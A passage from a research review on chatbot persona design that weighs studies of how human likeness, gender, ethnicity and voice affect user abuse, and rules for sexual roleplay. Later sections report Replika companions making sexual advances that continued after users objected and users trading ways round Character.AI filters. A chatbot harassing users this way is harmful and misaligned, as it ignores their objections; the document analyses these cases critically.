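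Typing a chatbot's name is a rough measure of treating it as human, though. "Thank you" followed by a name is friendly, but an exasperated customer may also use the name for emphasis. Customers typed the name an average of only 0.03 times per session, so most never used it.

Crolic and colleagues' result for low anger also seems wrong. They reported almost the same harmful effect at a low level of anger as at a high one, and concluded that the mere presence of anger might be enough. But they set the low level at one standard deviation below the average, which is about −1.64% angry words, an impossible value. The published effect matches their equation only if the minus sign is dropped. This doesn't affect the finding for very angry customers, but it removes the evidence that slight anger has nearly the same effect.

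The first of their experiments is more convincing because it varied humanness directly. Participants read about a camera that arrived broken just before a trip. Half also read about a delayed delivery, time on hold and being passed between staff, which were meant to make them angry. Participants then chatted with either "the Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie, the Customer Service Assistant", who had a face and said "I". A pretest with 101 people showed that Jamie seemed more human, scoring 4.82 on a seven-point scale of humanness, compared with 3.37 for the plain version.

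Among the 197 people in the analysis, those who had read the anger story gave Jamie 2.09 stars out of five and the plain version 2.58. With the neutral story, Jamie did slightly better (3.44 against 3.16), but that could easily be chance. In a parallel experiment with a sad story, Jamie did clearly better, at 2.53 stars against 1.90. So a human name and face put off angry customers, but not unhappy customers in general, and seem to have comforted sad ones.

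In the remaining experiments, a humanlike chatbot raised people's expectations of what it could do before they had talked to it, and these expectations accounted for the harm to the company's reputation among angry customers. The harm disappeared when the chatbot solved the problem or when Crolic and colleagues lowered the expectations.

This is the best evidence for the prediction that humanness matters mainly through expectations, because the effect disappeared when the researchers changed the expectations. It is compatible with the finding by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues that humanlike design didn't make GPT-4o seem more competent. They asked people after a conversation, when people had already seen what the chatbot could do, while Crolic and colleagues asked before one. A name and face may well raise expectations that four minutes of use then correct.

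The experiments leave open whether a disappointed customer goes on to insult the chatbot. Angry people may punish a company with a low rating because there is little point in shouting at software, so a half-star drop in ratings could replace insults instead of coming with more of them.

### A failing chatbot that explains itself

*Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also had people work with a failing chatbot, but measured kindness. The 244 participants knew the chatbot was an AI and labelled 20 pictures with its help. It was right about the first 12 and wrong about the last eight. It then apologized and blamed its working conditions, including dust, poor cooling and long hours.

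The researchers independently varied three features of the chatbot. It was either "Jamie" with a human silhouette or "AI-Bot-002" with a robot picture, it either expressed emotions such as sadness and self-blame or stuck to the facts, and it either used emojis or didn't. They scored how much comfort each participant's messages offered from 1 to 9, where scores up to 3 meant ignoring or denying the chatbot's feelings. They analysed the logarithms of these scores, but the scores below are converted back to the original scale.

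| Feature added | Perceived humanness (1–7) | Sympathy (1–7) | Comfort offered (1–9) | Willingness to help (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human name and picture | 3.21 → 3.64 | 3.71 → 4.34 | 2.4 → 2.9 | No clear change |
| Emotional language | 2.70 → 4.14 | 3.26 → 4.77 | 2.2 → 3.0 | 3.76 → 4.11 |
| Emojis | 3.20 → 3.65 | No clear change | 2.2 → 3.0 | No clear change |

Each feature made the chatbot seem more human and led participants to offer it more comfort. The comfort score was about 4.4 with all three features and 1.7 with none. But the typical participant whose chatbot had just one of these features offered very little comfort.

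Some of the extra comfort may reflect ordinary conversational manners rather than greater concern. A chatbot that laments its situation gives people a reason to be kind, whereas "That's okay, don't worry" would be an odd reply to a dry report about dust. The question about willingness to help is less exposed to this problem, and only emotional language clearly affected the answers to it.

Emojis raised comfort about as much as emotional language did, but didn't clearly increase sympathy. People may simply have matched the chatbot's chatty tone. If so, a cue can make users nicer without making them feel anything for the chatbot, and its effect on politeness may not depend much on how human the chatbot seems.

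A low comfort score also doesn't mean that a message is abusive. "That's not true!" gets a low score, and so would a message that ignored the sob story and asked for the next picture. Li and colleagues showed that humanlike features can make people kinder to a chatbot that has failed them, provided it apologizes and explains. But so few people swear at the chatbot that they would hardly affect the average, and the result therefore doesn't show whether the same features would stop them.

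### Condemning abuse and committing it

Many robot studies ask people how wrong they think it is to mistreat a machine. These studies are easier to run than ones that tempt people into abuse, but people's answers poorly predict how they behave.

In *Pay Them No Mind*, Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel (2021) gave 193 people a written story about someone mistreating a robot. Some were told that the robot could think and feel, and others that it only appeared to. The first group condemned the mistreatment a little more (3.27 versus 2.96 on a seven-point scale).

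In their second experiment, 67 people spent about ten minutes with Vector, a palm-sized companion robot, after reading one of two similar introductions. Those who had read that it had a mind again condemned mistreatment more, averaging 3.98 on a five-point scale against 3.57, a difference of about half a standard deviation. The participants then chose one of four reviews, two of them condescending, to go on public display beside the robot. Those who had read that Vector had a mind were not significantly more or less likely to choose a condescending review.

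People who condemned mistreatment more strongly were more likely to choose a condescending review. The odds roughly tripled with each extra point of condemnation, but the researchers hadn't planned this analysis and the estimate is very uncertain.

People who had grown fond of Vector might have chosen the two condescending reviews for their warmth. One read, "He knows he's just a silly little robot", and the other called it adorable. The same people would naturally object to anyone shaking it. Keijsers and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure participants meant to humiliate the robot. The experiment is therefore better evidence that believing a robot has a mind doesn't change behaviour than that concern for robots leads to cruelty, but with 67 people it isn't strong evidence for either.

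Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, showed people 16 video clips of abuse and found no significant difference in how immoral they thought it was to abuse a robot or a person. But Bartneck and Hu (2008), in *Exploring the abuse of robots*, adapted Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter tells participants to give someone electric shocks, and found that people had fewer qualms about shocking a robot than a person. People evidently respond differently when they watch a robot being abused than when they give the shocks themselves.

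Keijsers and colleagues also cite interviews with children who had abused a humanlike robot in a shopping mall. Most of the children saw the robot as more human than machine, and about half thought it could perceive its surroundings. The interviews show that a child can see a robot as human and still hit it, but they can't show how many other children left the robot alone because it seemed human.

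In the most recent robot study, *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), 201 people each watched one video of someone mistreating a robot. Viewers of the two robots with a more human form were more than a point angrier than viewers of a spider-like one. But the mistreatment also differed. The person in the spider video pulled off the robot's legs, while those in the other two kicked and pushed the robots and laughed, so some of the anger may have been about the laughter. The study is evidence about moral judgement rather than behaviour, because viewers had no chance to mistreat anything.

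Someone choosing a persona therefore can't rely on asking testers which of two versions of an assistant would be worse to insult. The testers would probably pick the more humanlike one, but their answers would be weak evidence of which one users will insult.

### Do the results conflict?

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. The Cleverbot researchers counted aggressive and sexual remarks. Brendel and colleagues also looked at how offensive the words were, and a humanlike persona could draw more irritated messages with fewer obscenities in them. A company that searches its logs for obscenities would then conclude that the persona had reduced abuse, while one whose staff labelled every insult would conclude that it had increased abuse.

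Whether the chatbot works matters at least as much as how human it seems. In Brendel and colleagues' study, humanness made no detectable difference to aggression when the chatbot made no errors. The harm Crolic and colleagues found disappeared when the chatbot solved the customer's problem. Li and colleagues' chatbot drew more kindness when it was humanlike, even though it failed repeatedly, but it spent the rest of the conversation apologizing. Users may react very differently to a humanlike chatbot that misunderstands them and carries on cheerfully than to one that admits the mistake.

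The findings are also confusing because some researchers studied humanlike cues and others studied perceived humanness. In the 2018 robot experiment, how much mind participants saw in the robot predicted abuse, but the features its designers controlled did not. Some cues hardly change perception. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Cohn and colleagues found that having a system call itself "I" instead of "the system" did not make it seem more human overall. Li and colleagues found that emotional language raised perceived humanness about three times as much as a human name and picture did. An experiment that finds no difference in abuse between "Jamie" and "AI-Bot-002" may therefore have changed perceived humanness too little to test whether it affects abuse.

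Of the three predictions, the one about expectations has the most support. Humanlike cues raised expectations, disappointed expectations made angry customers less satisfied, and perceived humanness directly increased frustration with errors. However, a humanlike manner also seems to reduce that dissatisfaction, which complicates the explanation. The prediction that humanness protects a chatbot has some support in the form of milder words and more comfort, but no experiment here showed fewer people abusing a more humanlike chatbot. If humanness itself provokes abuse, the effect should appear even when the chatbot works perfectly, but it didn't in the one experiment that checked.

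The provocation prediction could still be right, however. Paid participants have a task to finish and know that researchers will read what they write. Someone who seeks out chatbots to abuse is unlikely to take part, or to behave as usual if they do. The experiments also focused on aggression, and a persona could plausibly attract sexual advances without attracting insults. The only direct evidence here on advances is the Cleverbot correlation.

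No published experiment also appears to have randomly assigned users to either a more humanlike or a less humanlike persona on a current language model and counted the abuse. Li and colleagues came closest, but in their study GPT-4 wrote only the greeting and the opening of each reply, and the rest was scripted. Crolic and colleagues' simulated chat relied partly on drop-down menus, and Riquel and colleagues presented their experiment a year before ChatGPT existed.

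Newer models could change the answer in either direction. They fail less often at simple requests, so users have fewer reasons to get frustrated. Even a chatbot with a deliberately plain persona now writes fluently and seems to understand, so adding a name and a warm manner may make less difference than it did with scripted chatbots. But people also give current models long and important tasks, and an assistant that ruins an afternoon's work may provoke far more anger than one that misreads a question about a camera.

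If a humanlike persona increases abuse mainly after the chatbot fails, a company could get less abuse from a humanlike assistant that works well than from a plain one that fails more often. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a plain assistant fails in 10% of conversations, and that users abuse it in 4% of those and 0.2% of the rest. They then abuse it in 0.58% of all conversations. If a humanlike persona raised the rate after failures from 4% to 5% and changed nothing else, the total would rise to 0.68%. Keeping the persona but halving the failures would lower the total to 0.44%.

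## Choosing a name, gender, face and voice

Users make more sexual remarks to chatbots that present as female than to ones that present as male, and they probably insult the female ones more too. The evidence is more consistent for gender than for any other identity cue. Researchers know much less about what a name, face or voice does by itself, because almost every study changes these together with gender.

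### Female, male and neither

*Gender Affordances of Conversational Agents* (Brahnam and De Angeli, 2012) analysed the logs of nine chatbots. Three had a female body on screen, three had a male body, two had a gender but no body, and one had a robot body. The researchers searched the logs with their own dictionary of English sexual slang and derogatory terms. Users gave the female-presenting chatbots more sexual attention, swore at them more and applied negative stereotypes to them more often. Gender affected the style of the conversations more than their subject matter.

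Chatbots differ in many ways besides gender, and one flirtatious script could easily raise the average for a group this small. De Angeli (2009), in *Ethical implications of verbal disinhibition with conversational agents*, had already pointed out that designers put more work into making female agents attractive and realistic. So the female chatbots may have drawn more sexual remarks partly because they were more attractive and realistic.

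Counting words from a fixed list may also exaggerate the difference in hostility. English probably has more sexual insults for women than for men, so users might direct more of the listed words at female chatbots even if they were equally angry at male ones.

UTS's *Most AI assistants are feminine and its fuelling dangerous stereotypes and abuse* (2026), by law professor Ramona Vijeyarasa, reports that 18% of interactions with a female-bodied agent focused on sex, compared with 10% for a male body and 2% for a robot with no gender. Vijeyarasa attributes these figures to a 2023 experiment, but the three kinds of body match the 2012 study, so the figures may come from that study's logs. If they do, the 2% describes a single chatbot. Even a reliable 2% wouldn't show whether gender or other humanlike cues mattered, because a robot body removes gender and most of those cues together.

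Vijeyarasa also reports that the feminised chatbot of Bradesco, a Brazilian bank, received 95,000 sexually harassing messages in a year. This count alone doesn't show how common harassment was, because it would be 9.5% of a million messages but less than 0.1% of a hundred million. Bradesco also had no male version for comparison, so the count doesn't show whether feminising the chatbot increased harassment.

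In *The Effect of Visual Gender on Abuse in Conversation with ECAs* (2012), Silvervarg and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by keeping the task the same and changing only how the character looked. (An ECA, or embodied conversational agent, is a chatbot with a visible body.) Students playing a maths game for schools verbally abused the female character most, the androgynous one less and the male one least. In Vijeyarasa's figures, by contrast, the agent without a gender drew the least sex talk. The studies measured different behaviour, but it may also matter that an androgynous character still looks like a person, unlike a robot.

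*When sex, drugs, and violence enter the classroom* (Veletsianos, Scharber and Doering, 2008) studied 59 pupils aged 14 and 15 in two social studies classes. The pupils had to choose a site for a hospital in San Francisco and could ask questions of "Joan", a chatbot presented as an expert geographer and shown on screen as a white woman. Joan talked with 25 pupils on the first day and 26 on the second, in about 750 exchanges altogether. The researchers coded each message for features such as put-downs, flirtation, sexual content and tests of Joan's abilities. They concluded that pupils readily abused the character and treated it as an inferior.

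This appears to be the supervised classroom in which, according to other researchers, nearly 40% of students were abusive. Nobody can calculate the exact share from the logs, because they don't show whether the same pupils came back on the second day. The classes also had no male or genderless character for comparison, and Joan's keyword-matching software sometimes gave inadequate answers, which may have provoked some of the abuse.

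Veletsianos and colleagues suggest an explanation for abuse that doesn't depend on gender. Users may expect an agent to be a servant, see any independence as defiance and become abusive to put it back in its place. *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (2025) describes an incident that fits this explanation. A robot with a female-sounding voice, stationed in a cathedral, ended conversations when visitors kept straying from the subject of the building. When it cut off one group, one of them called it "a whore". The refusal seems to have triggered the insult, and the voice may have affected only the choice of word.

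But some users are abusive before the chatbot has refused them anything. The New Statesman (2021) reported on a university team that entered a chatbot with a female persona in Amazon's Alexa competition. Some of the abuse came from frustration with the system, but the team also saw severe gender-based abuse, sometimes at the very start of a conversation. According to Fast Company Middle East, research by Sylvie Borau has found that "female" chatbots are far more likely than "male" ones to receive sexual harassment and threats.

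### Exploiting an AI with a gender label

Logs can't show how the same users would have treated a different persona. *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2024) came closer by changing only a label. In the study, 402 people in the United Kingdom played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. They played for points worth money. Each player scored 70 if both cooperated and 30 if both defected, and someone who defected against a cooperating partner scored 100.

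Participants met a new partner in each of ten rounds. In eight of them, a label showed whether the partner was human or AI and gave its gender (male, female, non-binary or none). In reality, a computer chose every partner's move at random. Participants cooperated with 55.0% of the female-labelled AI partners, 48.5% of those with no gender, 47.5% of the non-binary ones and 40.3% of the male ones.

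Participants also guessed what each partner would do. Bazazi and colleagues counted a defection as exploitation when the participant expected the partner to cooperate. Exploitation made up 40.6% of defections against AI partners and 29.5% of those against humans, and the share was highest for female-labelled AI. On that basis, Trinity College Dublin's *Humans bring gender bias to their interactions with AI* (2025) reported that people exploited female-labelled AI.

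These percentages cover only the people who defected, so they don't show that a female label leads to worse treatment. The last two columns of the table give rates calculated from the published results, with human and AI partners combined.

| Partner's label | Choices to cooperate | Defections that were exploitation | All choices that were exploitation | Exploitation when participants expected cooperation |
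|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 58.6% | 48.6% | 20% | 28% |
| Male | 39.7% | 18.4% | 11% | 28% |
| Non-binary | 50.0% | 44.8% | 22% | 34% |
| No gender | 48.6% | 36.7% | 19% | 31% |

Participants exploited female-labelled partners nearly twice as often as male-labelled ones. They expected cooperation from 73% of the female partners and 40% of the male ones. When they expected cooperation, they exploited female and male partners equally often, and partners with neither label slightly more often. So the female label seems to have led people to expect cooperation more often, which gave them more chances to exploit their partners, without making them more willing to do so. The pattern could be somewhat different for AI partners alone.

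The difference may well be smaller for a deployed assistant. Most users expect an assistant to do what they ask whatever its gender, so a female persona can't add much to that expectation. Players also couldn't insult or proposition their partners in the game, so it provides no direct evidence about abuse.

### Ethnicity and age

Most of the evidence on ethnicity comes from comments about robots. Strait, Sánchez Ramos and colleagues (2018), in *Robots Racialized in the Likeness of Marginalized Social Identities*, coded 328 YouTube comments on videos of three robots that look like women. A comment counted as dehumanizing if it was objectifying, racist or abusive. They also coded comments on videos of three celebrities of matching ethnicity in the same way.

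| Ethnicity suggested | Robot | Dehumanizing comments on the robot | Woman | Dehumanizing comments on the woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Bina48 | 42% | Beyoncé | 11% |
| Asian | Yangyang | 36% | Liu Wen | 17% |
| White | Nadine | 18% | Cameron Diaz | 13% |

The white-looking robot got only slightly more dehumanizing comments than Cameron Diaz, while the Black-looking one got nearly four times as many as Beyoncé. The researchers take this as a sign that racism toward people extends to robots. That seems likely, but the difference could also partly reflect how many fans each celebrity has. The study also used only one robot for each ethnicity, so any other difference between the robots or their videos could have contributed. The comments were public remarks about the robots rather than messages to them.

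If the pattern does carry over to chatbots, a company that gives its assistant a Black or Asian face to represent more of its customers might find that it draws racist messages that a plain logo wouldn't have. Staff should look for these messages separately, because a small number could go unnoticed in an overall abuse rate.

There is hardly any evidence on the effect of a chatbot's apparent age. The closest is an analysis by Cyabra, a bot-detection company, of more than 40,000 social media profiles. Fast Company Middle East reports that female profiles received more than three times as many views as male ones, and that those claiming to be younger received the most. But these were views, not sexual advances, and many viewers presumably thought the profiles belonged to real people.

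### Faces and voices

No study here separates the effect of a face on abuse from the effect of gender. An experiment described by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute shows the usual difficulty. Its chatbot appeared as a small photo of a woman, a picture of a robot or a plain circle, and people disclosed more about themselves to the one with the photo. They may have been responding to a human face or to a woman, and the experiment had no photo of a man to help tell which. It also measured self-disclosure rather than abuse.

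Lazebnik and colleagues found that people stayed polite for longer toward an AI with a human face. That is a point in favour of faces, but it isn't evidence about abuse. A proper test would need male and female personas, each with and without a face. The nine chatbots in the 2012 logs included all four combinations, but only one faceless chatbot of each gender.

Voices are even harder to separate from gender, since most listeners hear a voice as male or female. Veletsianos and colleagues cite a 1997 experiment by Nass and colleagues in which people applied gender stereotypes to computers whose voices were the only hint of gender. Gaskell, in *Should Chatbots Have A Gender (And What Happens When They Do)?*, says that men are more likely to interrupt virtual assistants with a female persona, just as they are more likely to interrupt women. But interrupting is mildly rude, and a persona includes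 a name and manner as well as a voice.

We lack a comparison of the same assistant with and without speech. Having to speak might restrain people, because saying an obscenity aloud feels different from typing it. But a voice might also make the assistant seem more like a woman who can be harassed.

### The argument over female defaults

In 2019 UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, published *I'd blush if I could*, a report that argued against making voice assistants female by default. Its title is a reply Siri used to give to a sexist insult. According to Digital Trends' *UN finds voice assistants aren’t helping combat sexist gender stereotypes*, the report objected that these assistants may reinforce stereotypes and don't properly rebuff abuse. *Let’s Change the Subject* (2019), a study of assistants' replies to harassment, links the two problems, because a female assistant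 that responds to abuse submissively or flirtatiously reinforces the idea that women are subservient.

This argument could hold even if female assistants attract no more abuse than male ones. A household that gives orders to a female voice all day might come to associate women with taking orders, even if nobody ever insults the assistant. But the argument does depend on people carrying their attitudes over from assistants to women, and the evidence for that is thin. De Angeli raised the possibility as a question in 2009, and in 2026 UTS was still describing it as a risk.

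One reply to UNESCO is that users like gendered technology. *Is That Self-Driving Car a Boy or a Girl?* (Reese, 2023) reports on a study in which people felt less attached to gender-neutral technology. Participants gave their reactions to a self-driving car named Miuu.

Female personas may seem more human and be better received. Genetic Literacy Project's *Why are Artificial Intelligence (AI) robots and voices almost all women?* (2021) describes research in which people rated male and female bots on how human they seemed. In one measure, respondents placed a bot on the familiar drawing of apes evolving into humans, and in another they used a version that began with a robot. Because the female bots seemed more human, people expected more individual treatment from them in a health setting and felt more favourable toward AI there.

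If a female persona seems more human, then abuse studies that replace a plain robot with a female persona change gender and perceived humanness together. Several of the experiments on humanness reduce this problem by naming the chatbot "Jamie", which suits either gender. Brendel and colleagues found no extra aggression toward a humanlike chatbot that worked properly, so the extra sexual attention to female chatbots seems more likely to come from their gender than from their humanness. But that experiment didn't focus on sexual advances.

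The evidence on which gender users prefer is mixed. *The Effect of the Visual Gender of an Embodied Agent* (2012) found that 208 young teenagers in the United States and South Korea had more positive attitudes to an androgynous agent than to a male or female one. Even a strong preference for female assistants would not answer UNESCO's objection, since people might prefer them because of the stereotype it objects to. Some companies also don't need their customers to feel attached to a chatbot. Attachment matters far more for a companion chatbot than for one that resets passwords.

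A different reply is that neutral design doesn't work because people assign a gender anyway. *Alexa, Google, Siri* compared companies' claims that their voice assistants had no gender with the pronouns people used for them. It found that users tended to personify and gender the assistants, and that the assistants gave ambiguous answers about how human they were. But these assistants had voices, and some had women's names, so the finding may only show that people still gender a female-sounding assistant when its maker calls it genderless.

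People seem to see text chatbots differently. Verasight's *Most Americans say ChatGPT has no gender*, a December 2025 survey of 1,000 American adults, found that 82% said ChatGPT had no gender, 7% said it was female and 5% said male. Bazazi and colleagues cite earlier research in which people saw ChatGPT as male by default and as female when the researchers highlighted abilities such as emotional support. Participants in that research had to choose between male and female, or use a scale between the two with no midpoint, so nobody could answer "neither". The two results are compatible because most people don't think ChatGPT has a gender but will guess one if they have to.

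Silvervarg and colleagues also found that very few students asked the androgynous character whether it was a boy or a girl. The students may not have cared, or each may have already decided, and a designer would want to know which. Steeds, Torre and colleagues (2026) offer guidelines for measuring the gender people perceive in an agent. Any company that calls its persona neutral could use them to check whether users see it that way.

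### Gendered, neutral, machine-named or user-chosen

A clearly female persona may seem warmer and more human, and some users will prefer it. It is also the most likely to draw sexual remarks, so a company that chooses it should have a reason that outweighs them. A male persona probably draws fewer, and in the maths game it did better than an androgynous one. But participants in the Prisoner's Dilemma expected the least cooperation from male partners, which is a drawback for an assistant. Male personas can also reinforce gender stereotypes. UTS complains of a pattern in which "women serve and men instruct", and notes that IBM gave a male voice to Watson, its system for advising cancer doctors.

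A neutral persona could have a name such as Jamie or Alex, an abstract picture and no pronouns except "it". This keeps some of the friendliness of a human name and avoids UNESCO's objection. Neutrality is easy in text and difficult in speech, although developers have made voices meant to sound like neither gender. "As soon as you anthropomorphise you also have the problem of gender," the researcher Verena Rieser told the New Statesman. Users can also undo a designer's neutrality. Strait and colleagues cite a study in which abusive users seemed to assign a female gender to a genderless agent as part of abusing it, so a more carefully neutral design probably wouldn't have stopped them.

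A machine name, such as "Account Assistant", removes even more of the suggestion of a person. It looks like the safest choice for a text assistant that does routine work. ChatGPT's name suggests a product rather than a person, and few Americans think it has a gender, though its name is only one possible reason. The main drawback is that people sympathize less with a machine name. Li and colleagues found that people offered less comfort to a failing "AI-Bot-002" than to a failing "Jamie". A machine name also has little effect if the assistant speaks in a woman's voice, so the name, picture and voice need to match.

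Letting users choose addresses UNESCO's complaint about defaults, provided the female option isn't preselected. It also lets people who feel more attached to a gendered assistant have one. Gendered Innovations, a Stanford project, advises designers to involve a diverse group of users in developing assistants, which would help them decide which options to offer. However, someone who wants to harass a woman can choose a female persona. In the company's figures, the female persona could then appear to provoke abuse simply because the most abusive users had chosen it.

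## Setting rules for flirtation and sexual roleplay

Some users will flirt with an assistant whatever its name and gender, so its operator has to decide how far it may go along. The right rule depends on what the product is for, because a message that counts as harassment of a bank's assistant may be an intended use of a companion app.

### Who raised the subject, and what the product offered

A user who propositions a general assistant turns a conversation about something else into a sexual one. The operator does not want the advance, whether or not the software can be bothered by it, and the user is testing a boundary from the first message.

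Someone who flirts with a chatbot advertised as a boyfriend is using the product as intended. Their behaviour becomes adversarial probing if they try to get past the product's limits, for instance by rewording a request that a filter blocked.

Sometimes the chatbot makes the advance, for example by proposing to a user who wanted help with a story. In that case the user hasn't tested any rules, and counting the conversation as user misconduct would blame the user for what the chatbot did.

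A search for sexual words would lump all of these together. To separate them, whoever labels the conversations needs to record who raised the subject first and whether the product had offered it.

### How common sexual and romantic use is

Sexual roleplay seems to be rare on general assistants. Anthropic, which makes Claude, analysed about 4.5 million conversations for *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) and found that fewer than 0.1% involved romantic or sexual roleplay. In Zeng and colleagues' 2023 logs, users pressed for explicit sexual content in 0.32% of messages, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because this one is a share of messages rather than conversations.

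Low figures may partly reflect the rules. People who want erotica soon learn which assistants refuse to write it and go elsewhere, so an assistant that allowed it would probably get many more requests for it.

Figures for companion chatbots are harder to interpret because most count users without showing what they do. *My Replika Cheated on Me and She Liked It* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites figures of 10 million users and more than 500,000 paying subscribers by 2023 for Replika, an app that gives each user one customizable companion. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) cites a spring 2025 estimate that 72% of American teenagers had interacted with an AI companion. Neither paper gives the share who used one for romance or sex.

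### What people build on Character.AI

Kieserman and colleagues provide the best recent evidence on what users of a companion platform want. Character.AI users write descriptions of characters for a language model to play, and most of these characters are open to other users. The researchers collected 5,761,412 descriptions between April and August 2025. They analysed 1,468 of the most popular English-language characters and a random sample of 1,000.

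| Share of character descriptions | Most popular | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| Unequal power | 26% | 16% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| Unhealthy attachment, such as obsessive jealousy | 18% | 9% |

"Intimate" covers relationships from a spouse to a secret crush, and a character could qualify by being described as flirty, so the 63% may include characters not meant for sex. The researchers read the descriptions and not the chats, so the figure also doesn't measure the share of conversations that were intimate. Someone could discuss homework with a "mafia boyfriend", or try to seduce a character written as a history teacher.

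Of the popular character descriptions that gave a gender, 87% included at least one male character, and the intimate ones often gave the character power over the user, like that of a boss or kidnapper. This is compatible with the finding that female chatbots draw more sexual remarks, because Character.AI's users choose a character for the story they want, while a bank's customers don't choose its assistant. People who seek out a romance may have little in common with people who harass an assistant, so the popularity of male characters is not evidence that a male assistant would attract more advances.

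Of the popular descriptions that stated an age, 21% included a character aged 13 to 17, or about 5% of all popular descriptions. Most of these may not have been sexual, but the researchers found some that described intimacy between a minor and an adult, which would be unacceptable under almost any rule.

Kieserman and colleagues also studied 2,078 Reddit posts, mostly about Character.AI. Some users complained that characters turned sexual without being asked, even in roleplay about parents and children. Complaints about too little sexual content were far more common. Character.AI had tightened its filters over the years, and users said that the filters stopped replies halfway or blocked mild behaviour such as cuddling. Some posters asked how to get around the filters, and others were praised for sharing methods.

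So a limit on something a product seems to offer can lead users to test it. The posts can't show how often this happens, since people who post about a filter are more likely than others to have tried to get around it. They also don't show that the characters' humanness was responsible. Plausibly, though this is an inference, users expect a kiss from a character described as a devoted husband and are disappointed when the filter blocks it. They wouldn't expect one from a plain assistant that never suggested romance.

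Kieserman and colleagues collected the descriptions when Character.AI still admitted users from the age of 13. The company later announced, in late October 2025, that it would ban under-18s from the platform, and the researchers note that it has since restricted minors' access.

### When the chatbot makes the advance

Two studies of Replika recorded the chatbot's behavior rather than its users'. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025) examined 35,105 negative Google Play reviews of the app and identified 800 relevant to sexual harassment by the chatbot. Reviewers described unsolicited advances that sometimes continued after they objected. The 800 are 2.3% of the negative reviews, but the share of users who had this experience could be much higher or lower, because most people never write a review.

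Zhang and colleagues analysed 35,390 conversation excerpts from screenshots that 10,149 users posted on Replika's Reddit forum between 2017 and 2023. They sorted the chatbot's harmful behaviour into six categories, of which harassment and violence was the most common. People tend to post screenshots of startling or funny exchanges, so the excerpts are better evidence of what Replika could do than of how often it did it.

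Zhang and colleagues also classified the chatbot's role as perpetrator, instigator, facilitator or enabler, according to who started the harmful behaviour and how deeply the chatbot was involved. An operator could use these categories too, since a chatbot that makes an unprompted advance needs a different fix from one that goes along with a user's advance.

*Illusions of Intimacy*, by contrast, found that the first extreme message in a dialogue usually came from the user. Both patterns can be real, since a companion might usually follow the user's lead and still make enough unprompted advances to draw many complaints on a forum.

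TechSpot describes a *Wall Street Journal* investigation of AI companions that users had built on Meta's general-purpose platforms. The vast majority would engage in sexual scenarios with adults, and some steered the conversation toward sexting on their own.

A chatbot that flirts first may also change how its users behave, since they may reasonably conclude that flirting is allowed. Their replies will then look like sexual advances in the logs. This is an inference, but it gives an operator who wants fewer advances a reason to check the chatbot's own messages before blaming its users.

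### Replika's change of rules in 2023

In February 2023, Replika's maker, Luka, removed erotic roleplay from the app. Shortly before, Italy's data protection authority had ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of risks to children. The removal distressed many users. In late March, Luka restored the feature, but only for people who had signed up before 1 February.

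This was close to a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one thing for reasons unrelated to the people being studied. But it only partly separates the effect of the rule about sex from the effect of humanlike cues. The companions kept their names and faces when the rule changed, but many users complained that their companion had become cold or no longer seemed like the same character, which suggests that the filter also changed the companions' manner.

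The episode shows that taking sexual roleplay away from attached users can hurt them. Zhang and colleagues mention it, along with the closure of another companion app, as a product change that caused frustration and distress. The episode doesn't show how people would react to a companion that had never offered the feature, since new customers wouldn't have the grievance of losing something they had paid for.

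It also doesn't show whether a ban increases boundary testing. Before the change, a user could get an erotic reply with one message. Afterwards, the same user might try five wordings before giving up, so the number of sexual messages could rise even if fewer people sent them. The Reddit excerpts aren't enough to tell, because they record the chatbot's conduct and stop on 14 March 2023, before the feature returned.

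The partial return of erotic roleplay offers a better comparison. Luka restored it for people who joined in the last days of January but not for those who joined in the first days of February, and the two groups were probably fairly similar otherwise. Luka could compare how often each group insulted its companion or tried to get around the filter. The comparison would still need care, because the news from Italy may have changed who signed up in February.

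### What the AI companies allow

The major companies disagree about whether an assistant should have sexual conversations with adults. Anthropic's usage policy, as revised in September 2025, prohibits sexually explicit content, including erotic chat. Fortune (2025) reported in October 2025 that Elon Musk's xAI had already introduced more sexually explicit companions.

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a similar move, saying that ChatGPT would soon generate erotica for verified adults. The company delayed the feature twice and shelved it in March 2026 after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). OpenAI wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding, AFP reported in *OpenAI shelves plans for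 erotic chatbot* (2026). In September 2026 the feature had no launch date and ChatGPT still limited erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

Part of OpenAI's difficulty was technical. techyes, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that the company struggled to permit erotica while blocking scenes that involved abuse or lacked consent. At one point, its system for estimating users' ages misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time. ChatGPT had around 100 million users under 18, so that error rate would have misclassified about 12 million of them. OpenAI may have improved the system since, but an operator with a smaller audience faces the same kind of error.

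OpenAI has moved toward a less humanlike persona for teenagers. It lists romantic or sexualized roleplay among the higher-risk subjects that call for extra care with users under 18. In August 2026 it began moving every user it identified as under 18 to ChatGPT for Teens, which is supposed to avoid romantic language and any suggestion that it has feelings, according to *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026). In October the advocacy group Common Sense Media found that the promised safeguards weren't working as described, according to *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), so a company can't assume that an assistant will follow a rule just because it is in the persona's instructions.

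A company that builds on another company's model also inherits some of that model's rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, separates fixed rules from defaults that users or developers can override. A developer can adjust some of the persona's behaviour but can't remove every limit.

### Muse

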